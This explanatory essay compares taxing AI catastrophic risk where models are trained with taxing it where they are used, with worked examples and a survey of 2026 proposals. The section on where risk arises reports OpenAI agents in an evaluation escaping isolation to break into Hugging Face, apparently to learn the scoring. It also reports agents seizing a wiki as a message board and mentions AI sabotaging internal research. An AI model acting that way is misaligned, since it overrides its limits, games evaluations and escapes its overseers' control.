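# Taxing AI Risk Where Models Are Trained or Where They Are Used

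## What it means to tax AI risk at origin or at destination

Companies that develop AI impose some risks on people who neither build nor buy it. A criminal can use an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, and a model still in the laboratory may act in ways that its developers cannot control. Governments mostly respond to such risks with safety rules, or leave the courts to deal with the harm afterwards. They could also tax the risky activity, which would raise its cost and give companies a reason to weigh the danger to other people alongside their own expenses.

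A country that wants to tax AI risk must first choose what to tax. It can tax the building of models on its own territory, whoever the customers are. It can also tax its residents' use of models, whoever built them. In trade taxation, a tax on what a country produces is called an origin tax, and a tax on what its residents consume is called a destination tax. The two taxes cover nearly the same activity when a good is made and sold locally. With AI they can cover very different activity, because a developer can build a model in one country, run it on computers in another and sell access to it in many others.

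### How a corrective tax works

A corrective tax makes someone pay for the harm they cause others. It is also called a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who made the case for it in 1920. Faivre and Cen (2026) note in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that one of his examples was factory smoke.

Suppose a brickworks earns $3 of profit on each tonne of bricks, and the smoke from each tonne costs the neighbours $5 in extra laundry and doctor's visits. The owner pays none of that $5, so he keeps the kiln going even though each tonne leaves the town as a whole $2 worse off. The town then charges him $5 for the smoke from each tonne. If a filter that stops the smoke costs $2 a tonne, he will buy one and keep $1 of profit. If no filter exists, he has to raise prices, and only customers who value the bricks at more than their full cost, including the smoke, will keep buying.

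The charge has to match the harm from one more tonne, which economists call the marginal external cost. At $1 the owner would pay and keep polluting, while at $50 the town would lose bricks that were worth making despite the smoke. The charge also has to fall on the smoke itself. If the town had taxed bricks instead, a filter would not have lowered the owner's tax, so the owner would have had no reason to buy one.

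Both conditions are hard to meet for AI. The worst harms that safety researchers list have not happened, so the expected cost of a catastrophe is a guessed probability multiplied by a guessed amount of damage. If building a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the right tax is the expected harm, $10 million. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the right tax is $1 billion. Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk among the costs that developers leave out of their decisions about scaling and release, since the developer keeps the gains while the danger falls on everyone, including future generations. But they concede that its probability and size are "inherently speculative".

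Nobody can measure risk directly either, so a government must tax something that stands in for it, such as the money a developer spends on computing or the money customers spend on access. This creates the same problem as the brick tax. A developer that spends an extra $100 million on computing to make a model safer would owe more under a charge on computing, unless the law exempts that work. Legislators could grant credits to firms whose models do well on safety tests. Faivre and Cen discuss this option but warn that firms may learn to pass the tests while changing little about the underlying risk. They also object that any corrective tax makes a harmful activity more expensive without forbidding it, so a company that can afford the tax may simply carry on. That outcome is tolerable when the harm is smoke, but it is harder to accept when nobody can undo the damage.

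### Training, inference and tokens

AI developers use computation for training and inference. Training builds or improves a model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through it and adjusting it until its output is useful. It happens before a model's release and continues between releases. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Answering a chatbot question requires little computation, while a long job for an AI agent, a system that works through many steps by itself, requires a great deal.

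Inference is measured in tokens, which are small pieces of text or data such as a word or part of a word. According to *Will businesses be taxed for using AI?*, an explainer from the international law firm Squire Patton Boggs, AI companies typically charge for each token the customer sends and each token the model returns. A government that wanted to tax use would therefore already have a measure to base the tax on. The measure is imperfect, because the firm notes that a less efficient model can use far more tokens than an advanced one on the same task, so two businesses doing identical work could owe quite different amounts.

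Most proposals to tax AI activity would tax either training or inference. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, describe a compute tax as a levy on the computing power that developers use for training, and a token tax as a levy on each use of a model. Squire Patton Boggs, however, uses "FLOP tax" for a levy on both training and running models (FLOPs are floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that measure computing work). Faivre and Cen observe that a charge on tokens or paid access alone would miss much of the work, such as training, that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic do to produce their models.

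What counts as training is unclear. Many companies take a model they did not build and train it further to suit their customers, and Faivre and Cen worry that a tax on any form of training would discourage this useful adaptation and push those companies towards off-the-shelf models. A tax aimed at the risks of the most powerful systems would need a threshold to exclude such companies, and firms would have an incentive to stay just below any threshold.

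A single request to a model can involve three countries: the one where the developer trained the model, the one where the data centre answers the request, and the one where the customer lives. Here "origin" means the country of training and "destination" means the customer's country. Taxes on data centres apply where the computers are, whether they are training a model or serving one.

### The two tax bases

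An origin tax applies to training in the taxing country, wherever the developer sells the model. A destination tax applies to AI that customers in that country use, wherever the developer trained it. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) recommend research on one kind of destination tax, the token tax, which they define as a surcharge on inference at the point of sale. One advantage they see is that it captures value where people use AI, even if the model runs on servers elsewhere.

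Let H (home) be the taxing country and F (foreign) the untaxed rest of the world. Both taxes apply when a model is trained and used in H. Only the origin tax applies when a model is trained in H and used in F, and only the destination tax applies when it is trained in F and used in H.

| | Customers in Country H | Customers in Country F |
|---|---|---|
| **Training in Country H** | Origin tax and destination tax | Origin tax only |
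| **Training in Country F** | Destination tax only | Neither |

Governments have long experience of moving a tax between origin and destination bases, mostly through value-added tax (VAT), which businesses pay in stages, each on the value it adds to a product. In an example from the American Action Forum, a US think tank, a farmer imports goods worth 25 and a retailer at the end of the supply chain sells the finished product for 100, so domestic businesses have added 75. At a rate of 20%, a pure origin VAT collects 15 (20% of 75), whether the final customer lives at home or abroad.

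Two changes at the border turn this into a destination tax. First, the farmer pays an import charge of 20% on the goods from abroad, which adds 5 and brings the total tax to 20, or 20% of the final price. Second, if the retailer sells abroad, the treasury refunds 20% of 100 as an export rebate, and net tax revenue falls to zero. With both changes, the total tax depends only on where the final customer is. A border adjustment is an import charge, an export rebate or both, and a full border adjustment applies both at the full rate.

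The table shows how the same two steps would change an AI tax. If H starts with an origin tax and adds an import charge, it also taxes the bottom-left cell, where developers in F sell to customers in H. If it also grants an export rebate, it stops taxing the top-right cell, where developers in H sell to customers in F. The tax then covers only the left-hand column, which makes it a destination tax. A government could take one step without the other.

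Unlike a tariff, which falls only on foreign goods, an import charge of this sort taxes imports only as much as domestic sellers are already taxed. The Tax Foundation, another US think tank, reports that more than 170 countries have a VAT and that all of them adjust it at the border. The United States has no VAT but adjusts its excise taxes on petrol and cigarettes in the same way. These excise taxes may resemble an AI tax more closely than a VAT does, since each applies to one product.

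The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that issues the standard guidelines on VAT in international trade, describes destination as the international norm and notes that World Trade Organization rules permit it. Under a destination tax, all firms competing in a country pay that country's rate, so they compete on equal terms. An origin tax treats consumers in different countries equally, because a producer's tax is the same wherever the buyer lives. The OECD prefers destination because VAT is a tax on household consumption, and the revenue should go to the country where people consume. That reasoning does not automatically apply to a tax on risk, because the test for such a tax is where the harm arises and who suffers it.

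### Three kinds of harm

Building a model can cause harm before anyone has paid to use it. A developer might lose control of a system during training or internal testing, and the victims of a serious accident could be anywhere. Faivre and Cen argue that when a harm arises on the production side and nobody can reverse it, a government should put the price on the upstream activity itself, close to where it occurs. An origin tax seems to suit this case, while a destination tax suits it badly because it raises nothing from a model that the developer never releases. But training in F endangers people in H just as much, and H's origin tax does not cover it. H may also set its own rate too low. If the danger falls evenly on all of humanity and H has a twentieth of the world's people, a government that counts only harm to its own residents would charge about a twentieth of the full cost.

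Other harm stays where the model is in use. An automated hiring tool may reject good applicants, large numbers of false articles may leave local voters and newsrooms to check them, and a firm may replace staff who then depend on public support. Most of this harm falls on people in the customer's country, and it grows with use. Faivre and Cen find it more natural to tax close to the buyer in such cases, so a destination tax looks right. It covers every model sold in H, including those from F, and exempts the models that H's developers sell abroad. However, some local harms are poorly suited to any tax. Faivre and Cen suggest that putting a price on discrimination or loss of privacy may be wrong in principle, because it implies that some amount of the violation is acceptable if someone pays.

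The hardest cases are those in which use in one country can harm people anywhere. Somebody in F might use a model to write malicious software that shuts down hospitals in H, or to help make a biological weapon whose effects cross borders. H's destination tax does not apply, because the customer is in F. H's origin tax applies if the developer trained the model in H, but only indirectly, because the developer owes the same amount whether or not it screens its foreign customers carefully. The natural tax base for this harm is risky use in every country, which no single country can tax in full. At first sight, then, neither tax fits, and each covers a different part of the problem. The destination tax covers dangerous use by H's residents, though much of the damage may occur abroad, while the origin tax covers H's developers, whose models people use all over the world.

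A single model can do all three kinds of harm, so a government cannot sort models by the harm they do and assign a tax to each group. It has to decide which harm to prioritize, or accept that one tax will not cover every harm.

### A running example

Suppose a developer spends $3 billion training a model and sells $10 billion of access to it, $3 billion to customers in H and $7 billion to customers in F. H is considering a 10% tax on either the training or the sales to its residents.

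| | Developer trains in H | Developer trains in F |
|---|---|---|
| **10% origin tax on training** | $300 million | Nothing |
| **10% destination tax on sales in H** | $300 million | $300 million |

When the developer trains in H, the two taxes raise the same amount, but only because H's customers happen to spend exactly what the developer spends on training. The rate is a round number that isn't based on an estimate of harm. To match the expected cost of a catastrophe, H's origin tax would need a rate of about 0.3% if that cost is $10 million and about 33% if it is $1 billion, the two guesses above, so people who disagree about how dangerous AI is would also disagree about the rate.

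Changing one figure can make the two tax bills differ. If the developer stays in H and doubles its training spending to $6 billion, the origin tax doubles to $600 million, while the destination tax stays at $300 million unless the better model also sells better. If instead its sales in H fall to $1 billion, the destination tax drops to $100 million and the origin tax does not change. If the developer keeps the model for its own use, it owes $300 million under the origin tax and nothing under the destination tax. An origin tax therefore gives a developer a direct reason to train less, while a destination tax does so only to the extent that training brings in sales in H. Border adjustment would change these amounts.

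### AI taxes proposed or enacted by late 2026

By late 2026 legislators had many AI taxes to consider, but few were in force. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sets out options for American governments alone. Virginia's lawmakers approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use, apparently the first of its kind in the United States (Faivre and Cen). A House bill would tax tokens or AI revenue at a rate that rises with unemployment. Senator Bernie Sanders would levy a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to give Americans shares in them, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from model use, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* (Leddy) adds Senator Ron Wyden's planned excise on data-centre operators and Representative Andrea Salinas's proposed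 charge of one cent per kilowatt-hour on large data centres. *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (McElroy, 2026) covers the idea of a token tax to support British public finances. The stated aims are mostly to raise revenue, support workers who lose their jobs, or cover costs near data centres.

Discussions of AI taxes rarely focus on catastrophic risk. Gordon and Patel list global security among the concerns lawmakers hope to address through taxes, but they write that many supporters want to raise money for displaced workers. Even Faivre and Cen, who take catastrophic risk seriously as a harm to others, suggest that taxes on unusually high profits may suit the dangers of the largest models, and they acknowledge that such taxes are not based on the size of any particular harm.

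How one should judge a tax depends on its aim. Gordon and Patel point out that raising revenue conflicts with reducing AI use, because a tax that cuts use sharply collects little, and a tax that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down. They treat this as a weakness, and it is one for a government that needs the money. But a corrective tax may be working well when its revenue falls, provided it falls because developers have given up risky activity or made it safer. Revenue can also fall because the activity has left the country. Senator Mike Rounds, who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, told Roll Call for *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) that if the United States taxes AI, "it goes elsewhere". In the example, a developer that moves its training from H to F escapes $300 million of origin tax and none of the destination tax, and the danger from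 building the model is as large as before.

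## The case for taxing training where it takes place

A developer can build a dangerous model and never sell it. It might judge the model too risky to release, keep it for its own research, or lose control of it during a test. A tax collected where models are used would then raise nothing, while a tax collected where they are trained would still apply. The case for taxing training is therefore stronger the more of the danger from AI arises inside the companies that make it, rather than from what customers do.

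### Pricing harm at its source

A tax close to the customer works by reducing demand. It suits harm that grows with use, as Faivre and Cen note, provided customers can cut back or find a safer alternative.

A tax on customers does not suit irreversible harm from production. If the activity does its damage simply by taking place, a later fall in demand comes too late, so Faivre and Cen would price the activity itself. Their example of irreversible harm is the unrestricted availability of frontier models (the most capable of their time) without guardrails. They also say an upstream tax often suits the mere training of a large model better than a tax on customers does.

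The two taxes also affect the decision to train more in different ways. Suppose the developer in the example is considering spending another $1 billion on training. A 10% origin tax would add $100 million to the cost. Under a 10% destination tax, the extra tax would depend on the sales that the training generates. It would be $50 million if the better model brings in another $500 million of sales in H, and nothing if only the company's own researchers use the model.

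Investors can also pay for years of training before customers do. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing for a stock-market listing, that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *The finances of AI* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, its cash would cover more than three years of such spending, even with no sales.

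Faivre and Cen do not recommend a training tax for catastrophic risk, and they take no position on which instrument governments should prefer. The tax they suggest on unusually high profits from the largest models would only weakly restrain training, because spending on training reduces profits. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but still made an operating loss, which it blamed mainly on $5 billion of computing it had rented at short notice. A tax on that quarter's operating profit would have raised nothing. A profits tax may still be a good way to share AI's gains once they arrive.

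### Where the risk arises

The clearest recent evidence that a model can harm outsiders without serving any customer is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that hundreds of agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. A news briefing published alongside The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes how OpenAI agents had earlier taken over a largely defunct German wiki site and used it as a message board.

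A destination tax would have charged nothing for the computing behind the Hugging Face attack, because no customer was buying it. The attack shows that the risk to outsiders before a model is sold is real, though one break-in is far from a catastrophe and is not enough to establish how often testing goes wrong.

The incident also complicates the case for an origin tax. The agents were running a test, which counts as inference even though their only user was the company that built them. A tax on training alone would have missed them. To cover this kind of danger, H would have to tax all the computing a developer does for its own purposes, including experiments, evaluations and internal work. The argument for an origin tax, as the term is used below, depends on this wider base.

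AI use inside companies matters more as they use AI to develop AI. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to "close the loop", meaning that its models would help build their successors, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. Rijo reports that Anthropic wrote in an amended filing in November that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress, at which point its safety policy imposes extra rules. If an AI system makes a serious mistake in that work, or sabotages it, the flaw could pass into the next model before anyone outside the company has used either model. Nobody has shown that this has happened. But a company has a strong incentive to use its most capable systems for its own research first, which involves no sale.

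Law has only begun to deal with companies' internal use of AI systems. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how governments might regulate models after training, cites legal research that finds the European Union's AI Act applies to systems used only internally, with narrow exceptions. Ansari adds that regulators have hardly worked out what the Act's obligations mean for the day-to-day running of a model.

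How developers divide their computing shows roughly how much activity a destination tax leaves out. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between research and development (R&D), which includes training, and inference for its customers. Epoch AI checks its estimates against OpenAI's reported cloud computing bill for that year, $16.3 billion (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). For OpenAI's 2024 spending, it relies on press reports of $3 billion for training, $1 billion for research and $1.8 billion for inference. For Anthropic in 2025, it counts $4.1 billion of R&D computing and infers $2.7 billion of inference from the company's reported profit margin.

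| | R&D computing | Inference for customers | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, 2024** | $4.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 69% |
| **OpenAI, 2025** | About $8 billion | About $8 billion | About 50% |
| **Anthropic, 2025** | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |

Half or more of these companies' computing therefore served no customer directly. The share fell at OpenAI between 2024 and 2025, although spending on R&D roughly doubled. It may have fallen further since, because serving more customers takes more inference, and Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was twelve times that of a year earlier. The figures also measure money, and a dollar spent testing a new model could carry far more risk, or less, than a dollar spent answering customers' questions about spreadsheets. They show that a destination tax leaves a large activity untaxed, but they don't measure how dangerous that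 activity is.

They also matter for how H should define training. Epoch AI notes that most of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than the final training runs behind released models, and that other developers show the same pattern. A law that taxed only final runs would exempt most of the spending and give developers a reason to describe more of their work as experiments.

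### Choosing what to measure

The base of a corrective tax should follow the harm closely, and it should be something officials can verify and the taxpayer can reduce, as Faivre and Cen point out. The base could be the number of arithmetic operations a developer's chips perform, its spending on computing, or its electricity use. Under each of these, a developer could lower its tax bill without making its work safer.

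| Base | A way to pay less for equally risky work |
|---|---|
| **Operations** | Find methods that get the same ability from fewer operations |
| **Spending** | Sign longer contracts or wait for cheaper chips |
| **Electricity** | Install more efficient chips |

Spending is easy to find in company accounts, but a tax on it would charge different amounts for the same computing because prices vary. Epoch AI puts the rental price of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, at about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024, on one-year contracts. A 10% tax on an hour of the same computing would therefore have fallen from about 30 cents to a little over 20 cents. Prices also depend on the contract. Anthropic told investors that computing under short-term commitments costs it "significantly more" than comparable computing under multi-year contracts, so it would pay more tax on the short-term computing.

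Electricity is easier to measure because utilities already meter it, but it is less closely linked to risk. By Epoch AI's figures, a newer Nvidia chip, the GB200, uses 2,090 watts in a data centre where an H100 uses 1,453, but can in theory do 2.53 times as many calculations. A developer that replaced its old chips would use about 43% less electricity for the same computing, and might well use the savings to train a bigger model. An electricity tax therefore makes sense if the government is worried about the power grid, but is unhelpful if it is worried about the model.

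Counting operations comes closest to measuring how much training a developer does. Faivre and Cen point out that large companies could avoid a tax on purchases of computing by building their own data centres. A fixed charge per unit would address this loophole because it would apply to all computing, rented or owned. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use chips their parent companies own. The developer should therefore owe the tax, wherever it gets its chips. Whether officials could count the operations is a hard question about collection.

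Testing complicates any of these tax bases. Developers run evaluations partly to find out whether a model is dangerous, and a tax on all internal computing makes them more expensive. H could exempt evaluations, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in one. An exemption would therefore need conditions, such as an independent check that the test is properly sealed off, and the tax office would then depend on safety inspectors to determine how much each developer owes.

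### Thresholds

A threshold that spares small companies also gives larger ones a reason to stay just below it, and Faivre and Cen call thresholds based on training compute or model size "brittle" for that reason. How much firms restructure depends on how much tax they owe just above the threshold. Suppose H exempts developers that spend less than $500 million on training and charges everyone else 10% of their whole budget. A developer that increased its spending from $499 million to $510 million would go from owing nothing to owing $51 million. It would probably stop at $499 million or split the work between two companies.

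H could instead exempt the first $500 million for everyone and tax only the spending above it. The same developer would owe $1 million, and the developer in the running example, with its $3 billion budget, would owe $250 million instead of $300 million. Developers would no longer have a reason to stop just short of the line, but they could still gain by splitting a company in two and claiming the exemption twice. To prevent that, H would have to add together the training of firms under common ownership and count all the computing that goes into one model, whichever firm does it.

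### Setting the rate

In principle, the tax rate is the marginal external cost of training. For catastrophic risk, this is the increase in the chance of a catastrophe from one more unit of training, multiplied by the damage to people outside the company. If *C* is the amount of training, *p* the chance of a catastrophe and *D* the damage, the rate is *D* × (change in *p* ÷ change in *C*).

Suppose that training at $3 billion carries a one-in-100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and that spending $6 billion raises the chance to three in 100,000. Expected harm rises from $100 million to $300 million, so the right tax rate on the second $3 billion is $200 million divided by $3 billion, or about 6.7%. If the chance instead rises only to 1.2 in 100,000, the extra spending adds $20 million of expected harm, and the right rate is about 0.7%. Two experts who agree on how dangerous today's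 model is could recommend tax rates that differ by a factor of ten because they disagree about how quickly the danger grows.

Disagreement about the danger itself makes the range much wider. The earlier guesses for the running example gave rates of about 0.3% and 33%. Damage estimates also vary, because people disagree about how to value millions of deaths or the interests of future generations. If the chance, the damage and the growth of the danger were each uncertain by a factor of ten, the highest defensible rate would be a thousand times the lowest. The right rate would also change as developers learned to make models safer, or more capable with the same amount of computing.

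The rate is also the same for careful and careless developers. Two companies that each do $3 billion of training would owe the same amount, even if one seals off its tests and the other lets its agents reach the internet. Faivre and Cen note the long-standing finding that corrective taxes work poorly when the state cannot account for everything that affects the expected harm.

The tax can help even if a government does not know the exact rate, however. If one more unit of training does $7 of harm to outsiders, a $2 tax discourages only training that is worth less than $2 to the developer, and society is better off without that training. The danger is setting the rate too high. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, by ITIF, a US think tank that opposes such taxes, warns that higher costs would slow the use of AI in drug development, epidemiology, weather forecasting and fraud detection.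 ITIF is responding to proposals about jobs and revenue and does not weigh catastrophic risk, but the benefits it lists are real and are a reason to start with a rate near the bottom of the range.

Even a low rate could pay for supervision. Faivre and Cen report that Congress set aside up to $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests advanced models. A 10% tax on the single developer in the running example would raise thirty times as much. Legislators would have to reserve the money for supervision, as Congress does with the fees that fund tobacco regulation.

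### The nearest real taxes

No government yet has an origin tax on AI risk. The closest things are the taxes and proposals aimed at data centres.

Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), which is already law, data centre operators pay 1.1 cents for every kilowatt-hour they use between July 2026 and July 2028. The tax covers electricity that a data centre generates for itself as well as what it draws from the grid, which closes the loophole that Faivre and Cen worry about. When several companies share a site, whoever is responsible for the electricity account owes the tax.

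The rate is small compared with the cost of AI. A one-gigawatt data centre running at full power all year would pay about $96 million. Epoch AI estimates that such a site costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. If the owner spreads the building cost over five years, the tax adds a little over 1% to the yearly cost. On $3 billion of training, it would come to about $34 million, a ninth of what the 10% origin tax would collect.

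Virginia also puts no more than $600 million a year of the revenue into its general fund and refunds most of the rest to operators in proportion to what they paid. Revenue reaches that limit at about 55 billion kilowatt-hours. Beyond that, the industry as a whole pays nothing more for using more electricity, though a single operator that expands still pays a larger share of the total. A cap like this suits a state that wants predictable revenue without driving away an industry, but it would defeat the purpose of a tax on risk, which has to keep rising as the activity grows.

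Virginia's deal to tax data centers was meant to raise money. According to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*, technology companies had long protected their tax breaks in the state by threatening to go elsewhere, but Democrats in the state senate bet that they now had enough leverage and public support to demand more from the companies.

The two federal proposals have other aims. Representative Salinas's charge of one cent per kilowatt-hour would apply to data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity. Leddy reports that she expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies about 176 billion kilowatt-hours of taxed electricity. The money could go to public lands, affordable housing, infrastructure and the clean-up of hazardous waste. Senator Wyden's plan, published as a white paper in August 2026, would tax the gross receipts of companies that operate data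 centres in the United States and remove several of their tax breaks. His priority is to help people who lose out as AI spreads through the economy.

A gross receipts tax can miss the risk from models that a company trains in its own data centre, because the company pays itself nothing and the training produces no receipts to tax unless the law assigns a price to the work. Depending on how Congress drafted it, the Wyden tax could apply to the companies that rent computers to OpenAI for training but miss Google's training.

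All three levies also treat training and inference alike, and none of the 34 options that Ramzanali lists singles out training. The levies cover a great deal of computing that has little to do with frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 10% and 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Even a levy on AI data centres alone would therefore fall largely on other companies. Legislators could reuse the meters, tax returns and rules on self-supplied power from these laws, but a tax on catastrophic risk would need a narrower base and its own rate.

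### Misuse happens after training

Many of the harms people fear from AI occur only when someone uses a model. A criminal who asks a model to write malicious software does so after training has ended and the developer has paid the tax. The tax therefore gives the developer no reason to screen its customers, and little reason to charge more for each request, since the amount owed does not depend on how much the model is used.

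Defenders of an origin tax can reply that training creates the capabilities that criminals later misuse. If the tax makes a more capable model unprofitable and a developer decides not to build it, that decision prevents every misuse that would have depended on the model. This answers the objection for decisions about what to build, but not for decisions about whom to serve.

The defence is stronger for open-weight models, whose developers publish files that anyone can download to run the model. Nobody has to buy access, so a tax on sales may collect nothing. Ansari adds that companies can now fit abilities that used to need a large data centre into small models that run on consumer hardware, where cloud providers' usual controls have little effect. Training is the last point at which a government can identify a single taxpayer for such a model. If the developer trained it in H, the origin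 tax applies in full.

The same feature makes the tax look harsh, because the developer of an open-weight model gives away something many people find useful and then receives a large bill. Faivre and Cen mention that a legislature might exempt open-weight models from a tax aimed at harms caused by the pursuit of profit. The exemption makes less sense for a tax on catastrophic risk, since a developer cannot take back a dangerous model once others have copied it, whether or not it made any money.

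### Training compute is an imperfect measure of danger

The second objection is to using training compute as the tax base. Governments began to treat training compute as a sign of danger because, for several years, it predicted models' ability fairly well. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. An American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models above 10<sup>26</sup>.

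In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that rules that use the size of pretraining to identify dangerous models were becoming less effective. Pretraining is the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous quantity of text. Larger pretraining runs had improved models so reliably that developers could forecast the results. But by January 2025, when Caputo wrote, leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs and were improving models in other ways, including letting them reason for longer before answering. Rules based on the size of pretraining would then identify the wrong models as dangerous.

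Ansari goes further and says that training compute no longer determines capability for the most advanced models. Developers can get more from a model by running it many times on the same problem, or by building software around it that gives it tools and a memory. Ansari cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to stay under a training threshold, such as adapting someone else's smaller model or reusing parts of existing models. A developer can also do less training and make up for it with more inference. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that would take 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training in a conventional model might take only 10<sup>24</sup> if the model uses more compute on each request.

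A broad tax base addresses part of this criticism. The critics mostly discuss thresholds based on pretraining or training runs, but an origin tax can cover more than those. If H taxes all of a developer's own computing, the tax covers post-training (the later stages that refine a pretrained model), the experiments behind both stages and the company's internal use of its models. It also covers the original training of models that other firms adapt, if that training took place in H. OpenAI's R&D spending doubled between 2024 and 2025, which suggests that companies still expected to need far more computing for research, even as they found other ways to improve their models' abilities.

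Ansari's position is that training thresholds remain a useful way to decide which models to examine, but cannot regulate AI by themselves. This supports a reporting rule more than a tax. If a reporting threshold picks out a harmless model, the developer loses only some time on paperwork and evaluations. If a tax treats a harmless model as dangerous, the developer pays for harm it is not causing, while the developer of a dangerous model with a small training budget pays almost nothing. A tax therefore needs computing to be roughly proportional to danger, whereas a reporting rule needs only a loose connection. Credits for good safety results could bring the tax closer to the actual danger, but would make it easier to game.

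A broader origin tax cannot meet the part of the objection that concerns inference for customers. If every operation in Ansari's illustration costs the same, a developer that replaces 99% of its training with heavier inference cuts its training bill from $3 billion to $30 million and its 10% origin tax from $300 million to $3 million. The computing that makes the model powerful then takes place each time a customer uses it.

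## The case for taxing AI where it is used

A developer that replaces training with heavier inference owes less under an origin tax but more under a destination tax, because its customers buy more tokens. A destination tax also covers models trained abroad, which matters to any country without a large AI developer.

Most supporters of taxing AI where it is used want to raise revenue, so only some of their arguments apply equally well to a tax on risk. Several also favour exempting business customers, which would remove much of the effect of a tax on risk.

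### Collecting where the customer lives

Irwin and colleagues worry that AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries. American and Chinese companies make the leading models, a few smaller rivals are in wealthy countries such as France and the United Arab Emirates, and the chips are just as concentrated. A country like Argentina, which buys its AI from abroad, has little frontier training to tax, but with a token tax it would collect money on every token that a developer bills to a customer there.

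The developer could not avoid this tax by moving its computers. Irwin and colleagues point out that if a government instead raises its corporate tax or taxes automation, a company may run its models from data centres in a low-tax country. Technology companies have also long cut their tax bills by moving software and patents to subsidiaries in such countries. A token tax depends on where the customer is, so neither move would change the amount owed.

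A small country may still struggle to tax powerful foreign companies. When European countries introduced digital services taxes, which apply to the revenue of large online platforms, the United States threatened tariffs. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries act together, as the EU did when it passed its data protection law and its AI Act over American opposition.

The customer's country also needs some claim to the money. *The Digital Services Tax* (Cui, 2019), which defends the European taxes, offers one. A company can use the same software in many countries at once, and using it in one doesn't limit its use in another. Cui concludes that any rent the company earns from a country, meaning profit beyond what it needed to make the activity worthwhile, belongs to that country. A trained model fits this description, since a developer can serve Greek and Argentine customers with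 the same model. The computers that run it fit less well, because a chip processing a Greek request cannot process an Argentine one at the same moment. The argument therefore supports a claim to what the developer earns above its running costs better than it supports a tax on the whole price.

Cui calls taxing rent where it arises "distinct from and superior to" taxing it where the buyer is. Suppose a platform gives its service away in one country to attract users and charges advertisers in another to reach them. The advertisers are the buyers, but the platform would have nothing to sell them without the users, so the users' country should have a share of the rent. A free chatbot that carried advertising would raise the same issue. For a tax on risk, the users' country is the better choice, because the users are the ones who might misuse the model.

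Cui also argues that if serving one more user costs a platform almost nothing, a tax on its revenue may not change its decisions at all, under simple assumptions about pricing. That is an advantage for raising money, but it defeats the purpose of a corrective tax, which is to change decisions. The problem is smaller with AI because developers have to pay for the chips and electricity each answer uses, so a tax on sales would probably raise prices.

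### Taxing consumption instead of capital

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, start from the American budget. About three quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labour, and that source will shrink if AI replaces workers. Irwin and colleagues quote the pair's formula for the most that labour taxes can raise as a share of national income:

(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital owners, and ε reflects how strongly taxable work responds to taxes. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is about 46% of national income when workers receive 60% of that income and about 18% when they receive 20%.

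Korinek and Lockwood would raise most of the replacement revenue by taxing consumption. They argue that a tax on AI services that people buy, such as chatbot subscriptions, takes a share of the benefit once it exists, while a tax on computing discourages companies from building the equipment that produces those services. They compare the computing tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". They also see a case for taxing some goods more heavily than others as wages become less important, and suggest that easily monitored digital services could bear a higher rate than goods that people can trade on the black market. Korinek serves unpaid on Anthropic's economic advisory council, and the article states that the company had no input.

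The steel comparison is persuasive if the government only needs to raise money. But it assumes that making the steel does not harm the neighbours. Korinek and Lockwood's framework leaves out any danger from training, so it cannot be used to decide whether a tax on risk should fall on training or on use.

### Harm that grows with use

The best argument for a destination-based tax on AI risk is that some harms grow with use. Each extra hour an AI agent works in a company's systems gives it another chance to delete the wrong files or leak private data. If the agent works twice as long, the tax doubles, and the expected damage may roughly double too.

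Deliberate misuse is harder to price. Suppose residents of H spend $3 billion a year on AI, and some of them misuse it in ways that cost other people $60 million. A 2% tax would raise $60 million, which matches the harm on average. But a fraudster who buys $200 of access and uses it to steal $50,000 would pay $4 in tax and still go ahead. Nearly all the tax revenue would come from people writing reports and fixing software, some of whom would use AI a little less.

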